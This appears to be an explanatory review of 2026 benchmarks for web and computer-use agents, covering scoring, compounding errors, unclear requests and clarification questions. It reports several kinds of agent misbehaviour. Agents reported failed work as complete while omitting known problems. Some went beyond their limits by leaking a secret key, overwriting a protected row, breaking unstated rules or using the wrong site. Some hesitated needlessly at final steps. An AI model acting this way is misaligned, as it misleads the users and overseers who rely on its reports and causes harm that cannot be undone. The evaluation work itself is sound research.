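GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5% of its tasks, although OpenAI had reported about 93% for it on Online-Mind2Web. The low score is weak evidence of how well the model can use websites, because in at least half of its runs the browser recorded no web traffic and the model probably never opened a site.

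The tasks are short for people, who needed about four and a half minutes for a typical one. Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Sonnet's failed runs and found that bot detection had stopped eight and that five had got stuck at a login or signup page. In another run, the model GLM-5 had to apply for an apartment on Zillow and met a "Press & Hold" test that checks whether the user is human. It recognized the test but couldn't get past it, then switched to another rental site and submitted nothing.

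### Research that ends in a document

The tasks in *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) mostly involve reading and comparing, so none requires a checkout. The researchers recruited 248 people to label their own browsing histories and had GPT-5.4 join related sessions into longer tasks. This produced only 90 of the 200 tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves, and a model generated the remaining 80, all of them hard, from human-written examples.

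One task is to make a spreadsheet of exactly ten knee surgeons in New York City. Each surgeon's profile page must mention the right operations, all ten pages must stay open in tabs, and the spreadsheet must include a summary of which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 93 steps.

The best agent in April, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement in 44.5% of the tasks. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones, so the overall score depends heavily on the mix of difficulty levels. The score also depends on the limit of 100 steps per task, which Opus reached on 39% of the tasks. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, it completed far more tasks.

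The lowest scores come from *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, September 2026). In its 110 tasks, the agent gathers information from the live web and turns it into a Google document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is to prepare a talk on the history of video games for seventh graders. The title has to be in large, bold, dark orange text, and each of the five sections needs a source found on the web, a bold italic heading, a citation in the lower left, and a credited picture on the right. A program checks 22 such requirements, with help from a language model on those that need judgment.

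The strongest agent fully completed at most three tasks, fewer than 3% of the total. Its partial scores ranged from about 35% to 70%, depending on how the team counted. Gill and colleagues say mistakes in the visual steps often made the result unusable, even when the agent had done more than half of the rest of the task.

But the near-zero figure is probably too low. An expert rechecked 100 of the programs' individual verdicts and agreed with 82% of them. If a program wrongly rejected only 5% of the points that a deck got right, a perfect deck with 22 points would pass in full only 0.95²² = 32% of the time. The team confirmed that each program accepted one good example made by a person, but it might still reject a different good deck made by an agent. The partial scores are less sensitive to this problem, and even by that measure the user would have a lot of work left to do.

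### OSWorld 2.0 and its two scores

XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Many combine desktop programs with websites. The websites are 31 copies that the researchers host themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so CAPTCHAs and redesigned pages can't be the reason agents fail.

In one job, the agent must file a travel expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in the email account, matches them to bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email may arrive that changes what it should submit. Jobs have an average of 27 checkpoints, separate conditions that the finished work must meet.

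The researchers report both an all-or-nothing score and a partial score. If all 27 checkpoints have equal weight, an agent that passes 26 gets an all-or-nothing score of 0 and a partial score of 96%.

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, with an all-or-nothing score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In August, developers reported much higher figures, between 63% and 73%, but these were all partial scores, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists them as such. The 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra was also a partial score. The 73% was for Simular's agent, Sai, and came from the company's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026). Simular calls the figure a "success rate" in the opening but labels it a partial score in the charts, which give 28.25% for tasks completed in full.

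Most of the figures below come from the page that Steel.dev keeps for this test.

| Agent | Who ran it | Partial score | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab, June | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Sai | Simular, August | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | not listed |
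| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, September | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Sai, on version 2.1 of the test | Simular, October | 77.3% | 41.7% |

The choice of score can change how agents rank. Sai ranks above Opus 5 and Muse Spark on partial credit but below both on finished tasks.

The rise from 20.6% to 41.7% overstates how much the models improved. XLANG Lab revised the tasks and the grading in August. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the company also modified them for its own run. The software company Vellum reproduces Anthropic's results, in which Opus 5 completes 39.6% of the tasks, about eight points more than in the run by Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark. If Anthropic's setup raised Fable 5.1's score by the same amount, the model would have scored about 34% in Snorkel's. That is still a clear gain in under three months. Steel.dev has no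 results yet for the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in November.

Some of the failures also come from the harness. *StateAct* reports raising Opus 4.8's score from 20.6% to 26.9% with a harness that works mainly through code and leaves clicking to a helper agent.

### Precise visual work

*OSWorld 2.0* concludes from its recordings that agents seldom failed because they couldn't click or write code. Artificial Analysis also found that the leading models rarely misclick. Agents have more trouble with work that depends on exact shapes and positions. In one task, they had to build a support bracket in the design program FreeCAD from an engineering drawing. They read off the dimensions and produced a part that looked right, but its geometry was wrong.

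Slides cause similar trouble because a picture can show the right subject and still cover half the text. But precise visual work doesn't explain most of the low scores. GPT-5.5 averaged a partial score of 51.2% on the tasks that required such work, about the same as its 49.5% on all 108 tasks. Opus 4.7 did somewhat worse on those tasks than on the whole set.

### Information that the page doesn't show

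In about 40% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent needs a fact that appears in neither the request nor the current page. It has to either find the fact in an old record, as with the employee's details in the expense claim, or work it out.

Simular describes a task in which the agent books whatever vaccinations a patient still needs. The patient's record shows three doses of the hepatitis B vaccine, normally the full course. But under the requirements, the third dose must come at least 16 weeks (112 days) after the first and at least 8 weeks (56 days) after the second. In the record, the second dose came 70 days after the first, and the third came 40 days after the second. The third dose therefore came 110 days after the first, two days too early, and also too soon after the second, so the patient needs another dose.

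Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked hepatitis B as complete and didn't book an appointment for it. The booking site couldn't have alerted it to the mistake, because the site has no record of which appointments a patient still needs to make. Simular chose this case to advertise Sai, which got it right, so the case shows one way an agent can fail but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

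Agents sometimes get hidden information by extracting it from an application's internals instead of reading it from the screen. OSWorld 2.0 reports this behavior in about 14% of the 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. This approach can work, but the agent may miss a warning or rule that appears only on the page.

### Pages that change during the task

A page can change between the time the harness takes a screenshot and the time it clicks. On a mock hotel site called TravelHub, an advertisement drifts across the page while the agent is trying to book a suite. A person closes the advertisement without thinking about it. The agent picks the right point for the close button, but the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

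More careful reasoning doesn't help here, and may hurt if it takes longer. Some newer agents avoid the problem by writing a program that reacts for them. To play Chrome's built-in dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over obstacles, Sai wrote a loop that captured the screen, detected each obstacle and pressed the jump key. The final version made 96 clean jumps in 93 seconds.

The facts can also change during a task. In another task, the agent has to enter approved purchases in a workbook while colleagues post messages in the team chat. One message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Opus 4.7 missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. OSWorld 2.0 reports that agents tend to treat such messages as irrelevant once they have a plan. An agent that checked the chat before submitting would catch many of them, but it would have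 to know that a message might be there.

Only six tasks involve a moving display and only ten involve new messages, so neither can account for most of the failures on this test. Such changes may matter more in an ordinary office, where messages arrive all day.

### Many sources and many requirements

Most strong agents can gather facts from several places, as the list of surgeons shows, but they have more trouble deciding when to stop. In six of its twelve complete failures on Odysseys, Opus 4.6 kept researching until it ran out of steps and never created the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 more often stopped too early. In four of its seven complete failures, it wrote a long, sensible plan and then quit after a few steps.

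Both models failed every task that involved many parallel jobs. One was to plan a trip to all 30 major league baseball stadiums, choosing a real game at each and working out travel, lodging and local food. Both tended to get stuck collecting schedules, the first phase, and never reached the flights. Jang and colleagues suggest dividing such work among several agents, which seems sensible because the stadiums can mostly be researched separately, although the 30 games would still have to be put in an order that a person could travel.

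An agent can also lose details from its notes over hundreds of steps. Opus 4.7 kept much of the evidence for the expense claim through a long run, but the daily allowance and the attachments were no longer right when it submitted the claim. In the vaccination task, GPT-5.6 Sol read that the patient's name was "Jeniffer" but typed "Jennifer" on the forms four times. The site accepted the misspelled name, and Sol scored zero. Sai stored the name as data on first reading and copied it into each form, which is a simple fix for this particular problem.

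On ClawBench, some agents didn't use the site named in the task. When asked to order through Uber Eats, they used DoorDash or SkipTheDishes. That might not matter for a food order, but an agent that messages a landlord on a different site hasn't submitted the rental application the user wanted.

### Actions that can't be undone

Placing a wrong order may cost money, while a wrong search only wastes a few seconds. An agent therefore has to commit to an order at the right moment, but agents sometimes do so too early or too late.

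On ClawBench, seven of the 26 failed Sonnet runs stopped before the final submission. In one, the agent had to buy a cleanser and a serum from the skincare shop Soko Glam. It put both in the cart and stopped at checkout while typing the street address. Zhang and colleagues describe such cases as hesitation, but stopping mid-address looks more like an interruption. Other agents reached the final confirmation and never pressed the button. That may be the right behavior when the user hasn't approved the purchase, and OpenAI's booking demonstration stops there on purpose. But ClawBench tasks tell the agent to complete the order, so stopping generally counts as a failure.

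The judge also passed some runs that never reached the blocked message. About 215 of the 1,224 runs passed, but only 111 reached that message, so roughly half or more of the successful runs ended earlier. The rules allow this if the agent has done everything else and an accepted obstacle stops it.

In a DoorDash task, Sonnet 4.6 put a Big Mac and 20 McNuggets in the cart, decided both items were correct and continued to checkout. It never finished selecting the fastest delivery, and the message it triggered lacked the cart's identification number, so the site would have had no order to deliver. The judge also objected that the agent should have picked two boxes of ten, which seems wrong because the request was for "one 20 pc McNuggets".

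Agents also make the opposite mistake of acting without checking what the action will do. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting service GitLab, as its task required, but included a file that contained a secret access key. Deleting the file afterwards wouldn't make the key secret again. In the purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. An ordinary user could recover that row from a backup, but only if a backup existed and someone noticed the error.

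### The arithmetic of accumulating error

A simple calculation seems to explain why long tasks are so much harder. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step:

0.99³⁰ = 0.74, and 0.99³¹⁸ = 0.04

Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps on average, while Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0. An agent with a 1% chance of making a ruinous error at each step would complete 74% of 30-step tasks and 4% of 318-step tasks. To complete 90% of the longer tasks, it would have to make such an error only about once in 3,000 steps.

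The calculation is a good reason not to judge an agent by short tasks, but it predicts completion rates poorly. When Opus 4.8 took one action at a time, it averaged 190 actions per OSWorld 2.0 task and completed 18.5% of tasks. When it could request several actions at once, it averaged 482 and completed 20.6%. With a 99% success rate per action, the formula predicts that the completion rate would instead fall from 15% to less than 1%.

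Agents can repair many of their errors, which makes them more likely to finish long tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe a task that involves creating a poll with four possible meeting times on the scheduling site Doodle. Qwen 3.5, an open model from Alibaba, began by clicking through the calendar one week at a time, then switched to the month view because this was too slow, and finished the task. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the task, its chance of completing 318 steps is 4% with no repairs, 20% if it repairs half its errors, and 73% if it repairs nine in ten.

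Repairing mistakes better could help agents as much as making fewer of them, and there seems to be plenty of room to improve. OSWorld 2.0 found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of every model's activity. The share of errors they repaired could be higher, since one click may be enough to fix a mistake. But agents also noticed problems and submitted the work anyway.

Errors aren't independent either. On the same Doodle poll, Gemini 3 Flash sent a command in a format that the harness rejected. It then kept sending nearly the same command, in 125 of its 163 turns, until time ran out. After the first few rejections, its chance of getting the next step right was close to zero. A high step count is therefore partly a result of failure. Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 requests to the browser in its successful ClawBench runs and 120 in its failed ones.

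Different models also tend to fail on the same tasks. If the eight models on ClawBench had failed independently, each at its own overall rate, all eight would have failed on about 31 of the 153 tasks, but they all failed on 68. Some sites block every agent, and some forms are hard for all of them, so retrying a failed task with another model helps less than one would expect from the models' individual scores.

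No model in the OSWorld 2.0 comparison completed a task that takes a person more than about 163 minutes. But 44% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also hard for agents, which earned less than 30% of the credit on them on average. The number of steps is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent will finish a particular task. For example, Qwen 3.5 got through about forty screens of an insurance quote form, while Gemini 3 Flash couldn't get past one calendar.

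## Why is an unclear request a different problem from a difficult website?

On a difficult website, the goal is fixed and the page responds to each action, so an agent that sets the wrong filter can see the wrong results and try again. When a request is unclear, only the user knows the missing fact, so the agent has to ask or guess. In studies from 2026, agents usually guessed. Many of the guesses were right, so a good success rate doesn't mean that the agent knew what the user wanted.

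### What a page can reveal

In the Cecconi's booking, the agent can check the site to see whether a table is free at seven. If seven is taken, the site can't show whether the user would rather eat at 6:30 or at 8:15. The agent could easily book either table and still choose the wrong one. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes such a task as ill-posed even though the assistant could carry out any interpretation of it. People also tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, so they are unlikely to notice the gap.

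Some benchmarks are designed to exclude unclear requests. *StressWeb* (2026), which tests how well web agents cope with unreliable sites, gives every task explicit inputs and an observable result, so that any difficulty comes from the site.

The two problems aren't always easy to separate. Some facts that a request leaves out are in the user's email or calendar, and an agent should look there before asking. A page can also show that a request is unclear without showing what the user meant. In *VenusBench-Mobile* (2026), a test for phone agents, one instruction is to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four. The agent discovers the mismatch by opening the folder, but only the user knows whether one of the notes should stay.

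Searching harder doesn't supply details that the user left out of a request. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They removed or blurred details in questions from three benchmarks, changing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" to "pain relievers", for example. They gave three agents both versions and scored every report against the original question.

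When all the removable details were taken out of a question, the agents changed direction more often and found more new documents, but their reports met the original need less well. For the two agents whose citations the team could check, the sources supported the claims about as often as before. Checking only the citations would therefore probably not have revealed that a report answered a different question.

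### Ambiguity, missing details and unstated preferences

A request is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings, as "Book Cecconi's" does if the restaurant has branches in two cities the user visits. A request is missing a detail if it leaves out something the agent needs to do the job at all, such as the date. An agent can do the job without knowing an unstated preference, such as that the user hates sitting outdoors, but the user may be unhappy with the result.

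Preferences are the easiest of these to overlook, because a site often fills them in with a default. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user ordering a Filet-O-Fish meal with a medium Coke Zero and no ice from the McDonald's phone app. The app requires a choice of drink, but the ice setting is in a submenu, and an agent that never opens it will order a drink with ice.

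Their benchmark has 240 tasks on 25 apps and uses four levels of wording:

| Level | Example | What the agent must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | names the screens to open and the options to choose | how to carry out each step |
| Standard | names the meal, the drink and "no ice" | the route through the app |
| Incomplete | "Order a Filet-O-Fish Meal" | the drink and the ice |
| Ambiguous | "Order a hamburger meal" | the meal, the drink and the ice |

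If an agent succeeds with the standard wording but not the incomplete wording, it can operate the app, and it fails because information is missing. If it succeeds only with the detailed wording, it has trouble navigating the app.

Wen and colleagues logged three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent for two weeks and found 203 cases in which a researcher rephrased a question after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a time or place, 37% lacked a precise term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Three people are too few to show how common each gap is in general. In the experiments, removing limits or precise terms usually lowered the scores substantially, while removing preferences had a smaller effect that was often indistinguishable from chance.

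### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about every detail would be nearly as much work as doing the task by hand. *Value of Information* (2026) uses decision theory to decide which questions are worthwhile, an approach that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from the 1950s and 1960s. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then estimates how well its best action would turn out now, and how well it could do after hearing each possible answer. The average improvement is the value of the question:

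value of a question = expected result after the answer − expected result of acting now

The agent asks the question whose value exceeds its cost by the most. If no question is worth its cost, it acts.

When only one point is in doubt and an answer would settle it, the agent should ask if *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the loss from a mistake and *c* is the burden of asking.

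Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, and we count interrupting the user as a loss of 2 units. If a mistake is a loss of 80, perhaps because the booking is nonrefundable, guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 80 = 24, so the agent should ask. If a mistake is a loss of only 5, perhaps because the agent would just have to repeat a search, the expected loss is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the agent should go ahead without asking.

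The break-even chance of error is *c*/*L*. For the more serious mistake, it is 2/80, or 2.5%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 97.5% sure. For the less serious one, it is 2/5, or 40%.

The user may also catch a mistake afterwards, so *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and possibly being corrected. Suppose the user would catch nine in ten wrong bookings in time to change them at a cost of 5. The average cost of a mistake falls from 80 to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5, and the expected cost of guessing falls from 24 to 3.75. Asking is still slightly better than guessing, but if the user would catch every mistake, the agent should act without asking.

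Questions also vary in how much they disrupt the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a person with several tasks in progress, where a question about one task uses attention that the others may need. But an agent with other work to do can carry on while it waits for the answer, which makes asking early more attractive.

*p* is probably the hardest number to estimate, because an agent that doesn't notice a second reading will put its chance of error near zero. Following the rule, it will then act even if a mistake would be very serious.

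### Why tests without a user reward guessing

Many benchmarks have no user to answer the agent's questions. Suppose such a test gives 1 point for the right booking and 0 for anything else. An agent with a 70% chance of guessing right expects 0.7 points if it guesses and 0 if it stops to ask. A wrong guess and a question both score 0, so the agent should always guess, even if the same mistake would cause a real user serious problems. Training an agent to raise such a score will probably make it guess more.

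Something similar happened in Long, Du and colleagues' *LiveClawBench* (2026), a set of 134 assistant tasks that use copies of email, calendar and other services. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes gathered the evidence, identified the right action, and stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. According to *AI Agent为什么总是不稳定？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, they tended to stop so that the user could confirm the action. Opus averaged 68.8 points out of 100, slightly below the 70.2 of Qwen3.6-Flash, a much lighter model. As on ClawBench, the score doesn't distinguish needless hesitation from a reasonable question.

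Sun and colleagues guard against lucky guesses by making the default wrong. If the app selects Coke, the user in their test wants Coke Zero, so an agent can't succeed by leaving the defaults alone. But this makes guessing look worse than it is in ordinary use, since developers often choose defaults that suit most people.

Even a task that looks clear may contain a hidden requirement. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses a language model to find requirements that a benchmark's checking program tests but the instruction leaves unclear, such as an exact file name, and adds them to the instruction. An agent given the original instruction may fail simply because it chose a different file name, and the benchmark would record that as poor computer use.

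### Explicit routes and explicit goals

A request can be clear about what the user wants without saying how to find it. *SGR-BENCH* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of leaving out the search method on specialized data sites, where the answer appears only after the agent sets the right combination of filters, such as an agency, a region and a reporting period. It has 50 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same answer, but one explains the logic of the search and the other states only what the user wants to know.

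The explanation made little difference on average. Eleven systems that could search and read pages averaged 48.7 out of 100 with it and 46.8 without it on a score that penalizes both missing and wrong entries. When a whole row had to be right, they did slightly better without it (27.9 against 25.7). Without the explanation, seven systems got a lower entry score and four got a higher one. Qwen3.6-Plus lost almost 15 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained nearly 9.

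Li and colleagues discarded ambiguous tasks, so even the shorter wording made clear what the user wanted, and this result doesn't show that unclear requests are harmless. The study is better evidence about difficult websites. GPT-5.5, the best system, scored only 43.4 on complete rows. In the 156 failed runs that the team reviewed, the agents often reached a relevant source and then went wrong on the site. They drifted into the wrong range of results in 37.2% of these runs and applied the wrong criterion in 27.6%.

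### What the complexity scores measure

Long and colleagues labeled every LiveClawBench task with the difficulties it contains. The six possible labels include work across several services, a corrupted starting state, an implicit goal, and changes during the task. A task's labels form its complexity profile. The team then estimated how much of the variation in each model's scores the profile explained and how much the subject area (such as coding or daily life) explained.

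The profile explained more of the variation than the subject area did for the five best models (18.6% against 9.6%) and the middle group (21.1% against 12.9%), but slightly less for the weakest models (16.1% against 17.7%). This may be because weak models still lack basic skills in some areas, while stronger ones have the basics and differ more in how they handle complications. About 72% of the variation for the best models remained unexplained.

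The separate labels are more useful than these figures for judging whether unclear requests or difficult software matter more, because the profile includes both. Compared with tasks that had no complications, average scores were 17.4 points lower on tasks with an implicit goal and 11.6 points lower on tasks that involved several services. They were 20.6 points lower on tasks where the agent had to recheck its result after something had changed, although few tasks had that label. Many tasks have more than one label, so other difficulties may account for some of the 17.4 points.

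Reviewers confirmed that every task could be solved, so the agent could presumably infer the implicit goals from the request or from the user's files and messages. The lower scores suggest that agents often fail to work out what a user means even when the evidence is available. Their behavior changed relatively little in these runs. They carried out a plausible procedure for the wrong goal, and a user watching the screen might not have noticed anything unusual.

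### Removing information from the same task

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating unclear requests in *AM-Bench*, though they use command-line and other tool-based tasks instead of websites. They wrote a complete version of each of 48 tasks, then made the goal, the context (such as which source to use) or the constraints (rules about what the agent may do) either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request for a file's line count became a request for a "suitable summary" in one version, and in another it named the file without saying what to produce.

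They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. The other success rates were much lower:

| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Missing information hurt the agents' performance more than ambiguity did in every row of the table. The agents also used about 60% more tokens when the context was unclear than when the instructions were complete, possibly because they were comparing candidate sources.

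When a constraint was missing, the agents finished the work about as often as before (77.5% of runs, against 77.0%), but the result was zero because every finished run broke a rule that the request no longer mentioned. The tasks included tools that could reach protected information, so a rule such as "don't open this profile" was easy to break unknowingly. A person in the agent's position might have broken it too. These runs are therefore better evidence that stating the rules matters than that the agents have poor judgment.

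GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first and second of the five models when the instructions were complete, but fourth and fifth on average across the unclear versions. Skill at carrying out a clear task apparently doesn't reliably predict how a model will handle an unclear one, at least when nobody answers its questions.

### A browser test with someone to ask

The most direct recent evidence on browser agents comes from *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026). In its tasks, the user wears a camera, and the agent sees the video along with copies of Amazon, YouTube or Google Maps. A request such as "find one like this" may depend on what the user is looking at.

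In 28 of the tasks, the opening scene contains several things the user could mean. The agent can ask, and its first question gets a prepared reply that identifies the right one. Asking uses one of the agent's 20 steps. For comparison, the team also ran every task with the final request stated explicitly in text and no video.

The table gives the success rates on these 28 tasks. The last column gives the drop between the same two conditions on 142 other tasks, where the user adds to or changes the request partway through but the agent doesn't need to ask what they mean.

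| Model | Spelled out | Unclear, with video | Drop | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 100% | 82.1% | 18 points | 4 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 75.0% | 25 points | 11 points |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 96.4% | 71.4% | 25 points | 13 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 50.0% | 50 points | 18 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.9% | 39.3% | 54 points | 34 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.9% | 57.1% | 36 points | 32 points |

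All six models could nearly always operate these sites when they knew what the user wanted. The drop on the unclear tasks averages 35 points, but part of it comes from the difficulty of understanding video. The other tasks also involve video, and their average drop is 18 points. The remaining 17 points may be due to the unclear reference. This estimate is rough because the two groups of tasks differ in other ways and 28 tasks is a small sample.

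Across the six models, the agents asked a question in only 3 of 168 runs, and all three succeeded. Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 78 successful runs by the four strongest models. In 69 of them, the agent had chosen an item while at least two readings of the request still called for different choices. Under a conventional success rate, all 69 would count as evidence that the agent understood the request.

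The guesses may still have been sensible. These four models succeeded in 78 of 112 runs, or about 70%, which is better than choosing at random between two equally likely items. They failed about 30% of the time, the same as the chance of error in the worked example. An agent could reasonably take that risk when saving a video to a playlist, but it should ask before buying something the user can't return.

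### From inference to conversation

Early work on unclear tasks tested whether a model could infer the answer. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced an earlier benchmark also called AmbiBench. A model had to label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with an X or a Y, without always being told whether the label depended on the animal or on the outdoor location. With more labeled examples, up to 20, it could work out which feature mattered. The best OpenAI model of the time did this better than the human participants. But the examples contained the missing information, and the model could not ask for it.

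Later benchmarks added a user the agent could talk to. τ-bench (2024) required agents to use tools and talk with users in tasks such as airline booking. UserBench (2025) used simulated users who revealed their preferences gradually. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) studied underspecified requests in software engineering. These tests could measure whether an agent obtained the missing information, but they didn't involve operating ordinary websites.

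The 2026 studies outside the browser also found that agents seldom ask about unclear instructions. In AM-Bench, agents using three of the four harnesses asked a question in about 9% to 11% of the runs with unclear instructions, averaged across models, compared with 26.6% for the fourth harness, NullClaw. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model, so a developer may be able to get an agent to ask more often without changing the model.

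Nobody answered the agents' questions in AM-Bench, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped by assuming that an agent that asked would then do as well as it had with complete instructions. Under that assumption, success would rise by 24 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when a constraint was missing. An agent with no goal can hardly start, so it has an obvious reason to ask, whereas it can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing.

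Wen and colleagues found the same problem in research agents. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons, perhaps because agents noticed only the most serious gaps. Stating the assumption is still useful because the user can see what the agent got wrong. Two of the three agents were small specialized models and the third was GPT-5.4, so newer systems may behave differently.

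How often an agent asks for clarification also varies from task to task. In a second set of EgoUseBench tasks, which combined unclear references with other changes, Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained an answer at 26 of 68 opportunities, although it had asked in only 1 of the 28 simpler tasks. Chen and colleagues don't clearly explain the difference. Training can also change how often an agent asks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague requests and decided correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including clear ones. That test used written instructions and no website, so the agent didn't have to notice a gap in the middle of a long browser task.

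### Asking well and using the answer

Sun and colleagues count four kinds of bad question in their phone benchmark:

- asking for something the user has already said
- asking about something that doesn't matter to the user
- asking the user to choose without giving the options
- asking permission for a trivial step, such as whether to click a button

They also measure what share of the missing information the agent obtains. If the user hasn't specified the drink or the ice and the agent asks only about the drink, it gets half. This is a better measure than the number of questions, since an agent could ask five and learn nothing.

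*Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, found that performance often leveled off or fell as agents asked more questions, because irrelevant or unusable answers offset the useful ones. Its trained model, which favored questions that mattered to the task and that the user could answer, matched GPT-5's result with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. The Computer Agent Arena votes, which favored agents that asked one or two questions, fit this pattern.

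Under the same rule for asking, too many questions can be worse than a guess. In the booking example, one good question adds a loss of 2 and avoids an expected loss of 24. Asking 13 questions to settle the same point would add a loss of 26, more than the expected loss from guessing. The user might also stop reading the questions carefully, which would make even the important one less useful.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites a study by Gulati and colleagues, who found that the value of a clarification depends on what is missing and how far into the task the answer arrives. A late answer may require the agent to undo work that an early one would have prevented.

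In an EgoUseBench experiment on 98 tasks, the user sent a follow-up request that the agent hadn't asked for, either while the agent was working or after it had finished. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded 73.5% of the time when the request came during the work and 53.1% when it came afterward. GPT-6.1 Terra fell from 89.8% to 81.6%. The agents had fewer steps left when the request came late, which explains some of the drop, but they also failed to undo earlier work that the request had made obsolete. In one run, DeepSeek had saved a lesson on ironing T-shirts when the user asked for a tutorial on operating the iron instead. It found and saved a suitable tutorial but didn't remove the old lesson, even though it had steps left.

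If an agent has already started acting when the user clarifies a request, it has to work out which of its earlier actions no longer fit and reverse them. On a real site, some of those actions may be irreversible. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives this as a reason to settle doubts before using a tool.

### Which difficulty is greater?

How much difficulty an unclear request adds depends on the model and the site. On the simple copied sites in EgoUseBench, unclear requests were the greater difficulty for the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which completed all 28 tasks when the request was spelled out and failed 5 when it was not. It lost far less on tasks that involved video but no unclear reference. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B also had large losses from video and changing requests, so a clearer reference would have removed a smaller share of their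 difficulty.

A strong model that knows exactly what the user wants can still fail at specialized or long tasks because the work is hard. GPT-5.5 got fewer than half of the complete rows right in SGR-BENCH, where the goals were clear. In OSWorld 2.0, the best agents finished only about 42% of the jobs. Clearer wording might help with some of these tasks, but it wouldn't stop an agent from setting filters incorrectly or misreading a receipt.

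The studies don't show whether unclear requests or difficult websites are generally harder for agents. Researchers can make a request almost impossible to fulfill by removing its goal, or a website almost impossible to use by adding enough filters, so the size of each effect depends partly on their choices. None of these studies varies both difficulties independently on the same tasks, with a user available to answer questions. LiveClawBench comes closest to measuring both on one scale, but its labels overlap and its agents are supposed to infer the goal without help.

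As agents get better at clicking and reading, unclear requests will probably account for a growing share of their failures on ordinary sites. Those skills can bring an agent closer to 100% on a clear task, but they don't help it work out which of two acceptable tables the user would prefer.

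## Do agents know when they have failed?

Agents often don't know when they have failed. When an agent makes a mistake in a browser task, its closing message usually still presents the work as finished. Many of these false success reports seem to be honest errors, because the agent misread something and had no reason to doubt the result. But in some tests from late 2026, agents left out problems they had already run into.

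### Checking against the request

An agent can carry out its plan perfectly and still get the task wrong if the plan itself contains a mistake. Suppose a user wants a table on Friday the 12th, but the agent's plan has Friday the 5th. The agent sets the calendar to the 5th and sees a confirmation page that matches its plan. To catch the mistake, it has to compare the confirmation with the user's original request.

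Checking a result also takes different information from choosing the next click, which mostly depends on the current page. To check the result, the agent needs every condition in the request and the state of the site after its last action. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing in the answer points to them. If the user asks for a complete list, every item the agent returns may be correct even though others are missing.

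### Office work reported as done

In its December 2026 office study, Artificial Analysis told agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. Agents lost points on 400 of the attempts they finished. In 349 of those (87%), they reported the work as done without mentioning any limitations.

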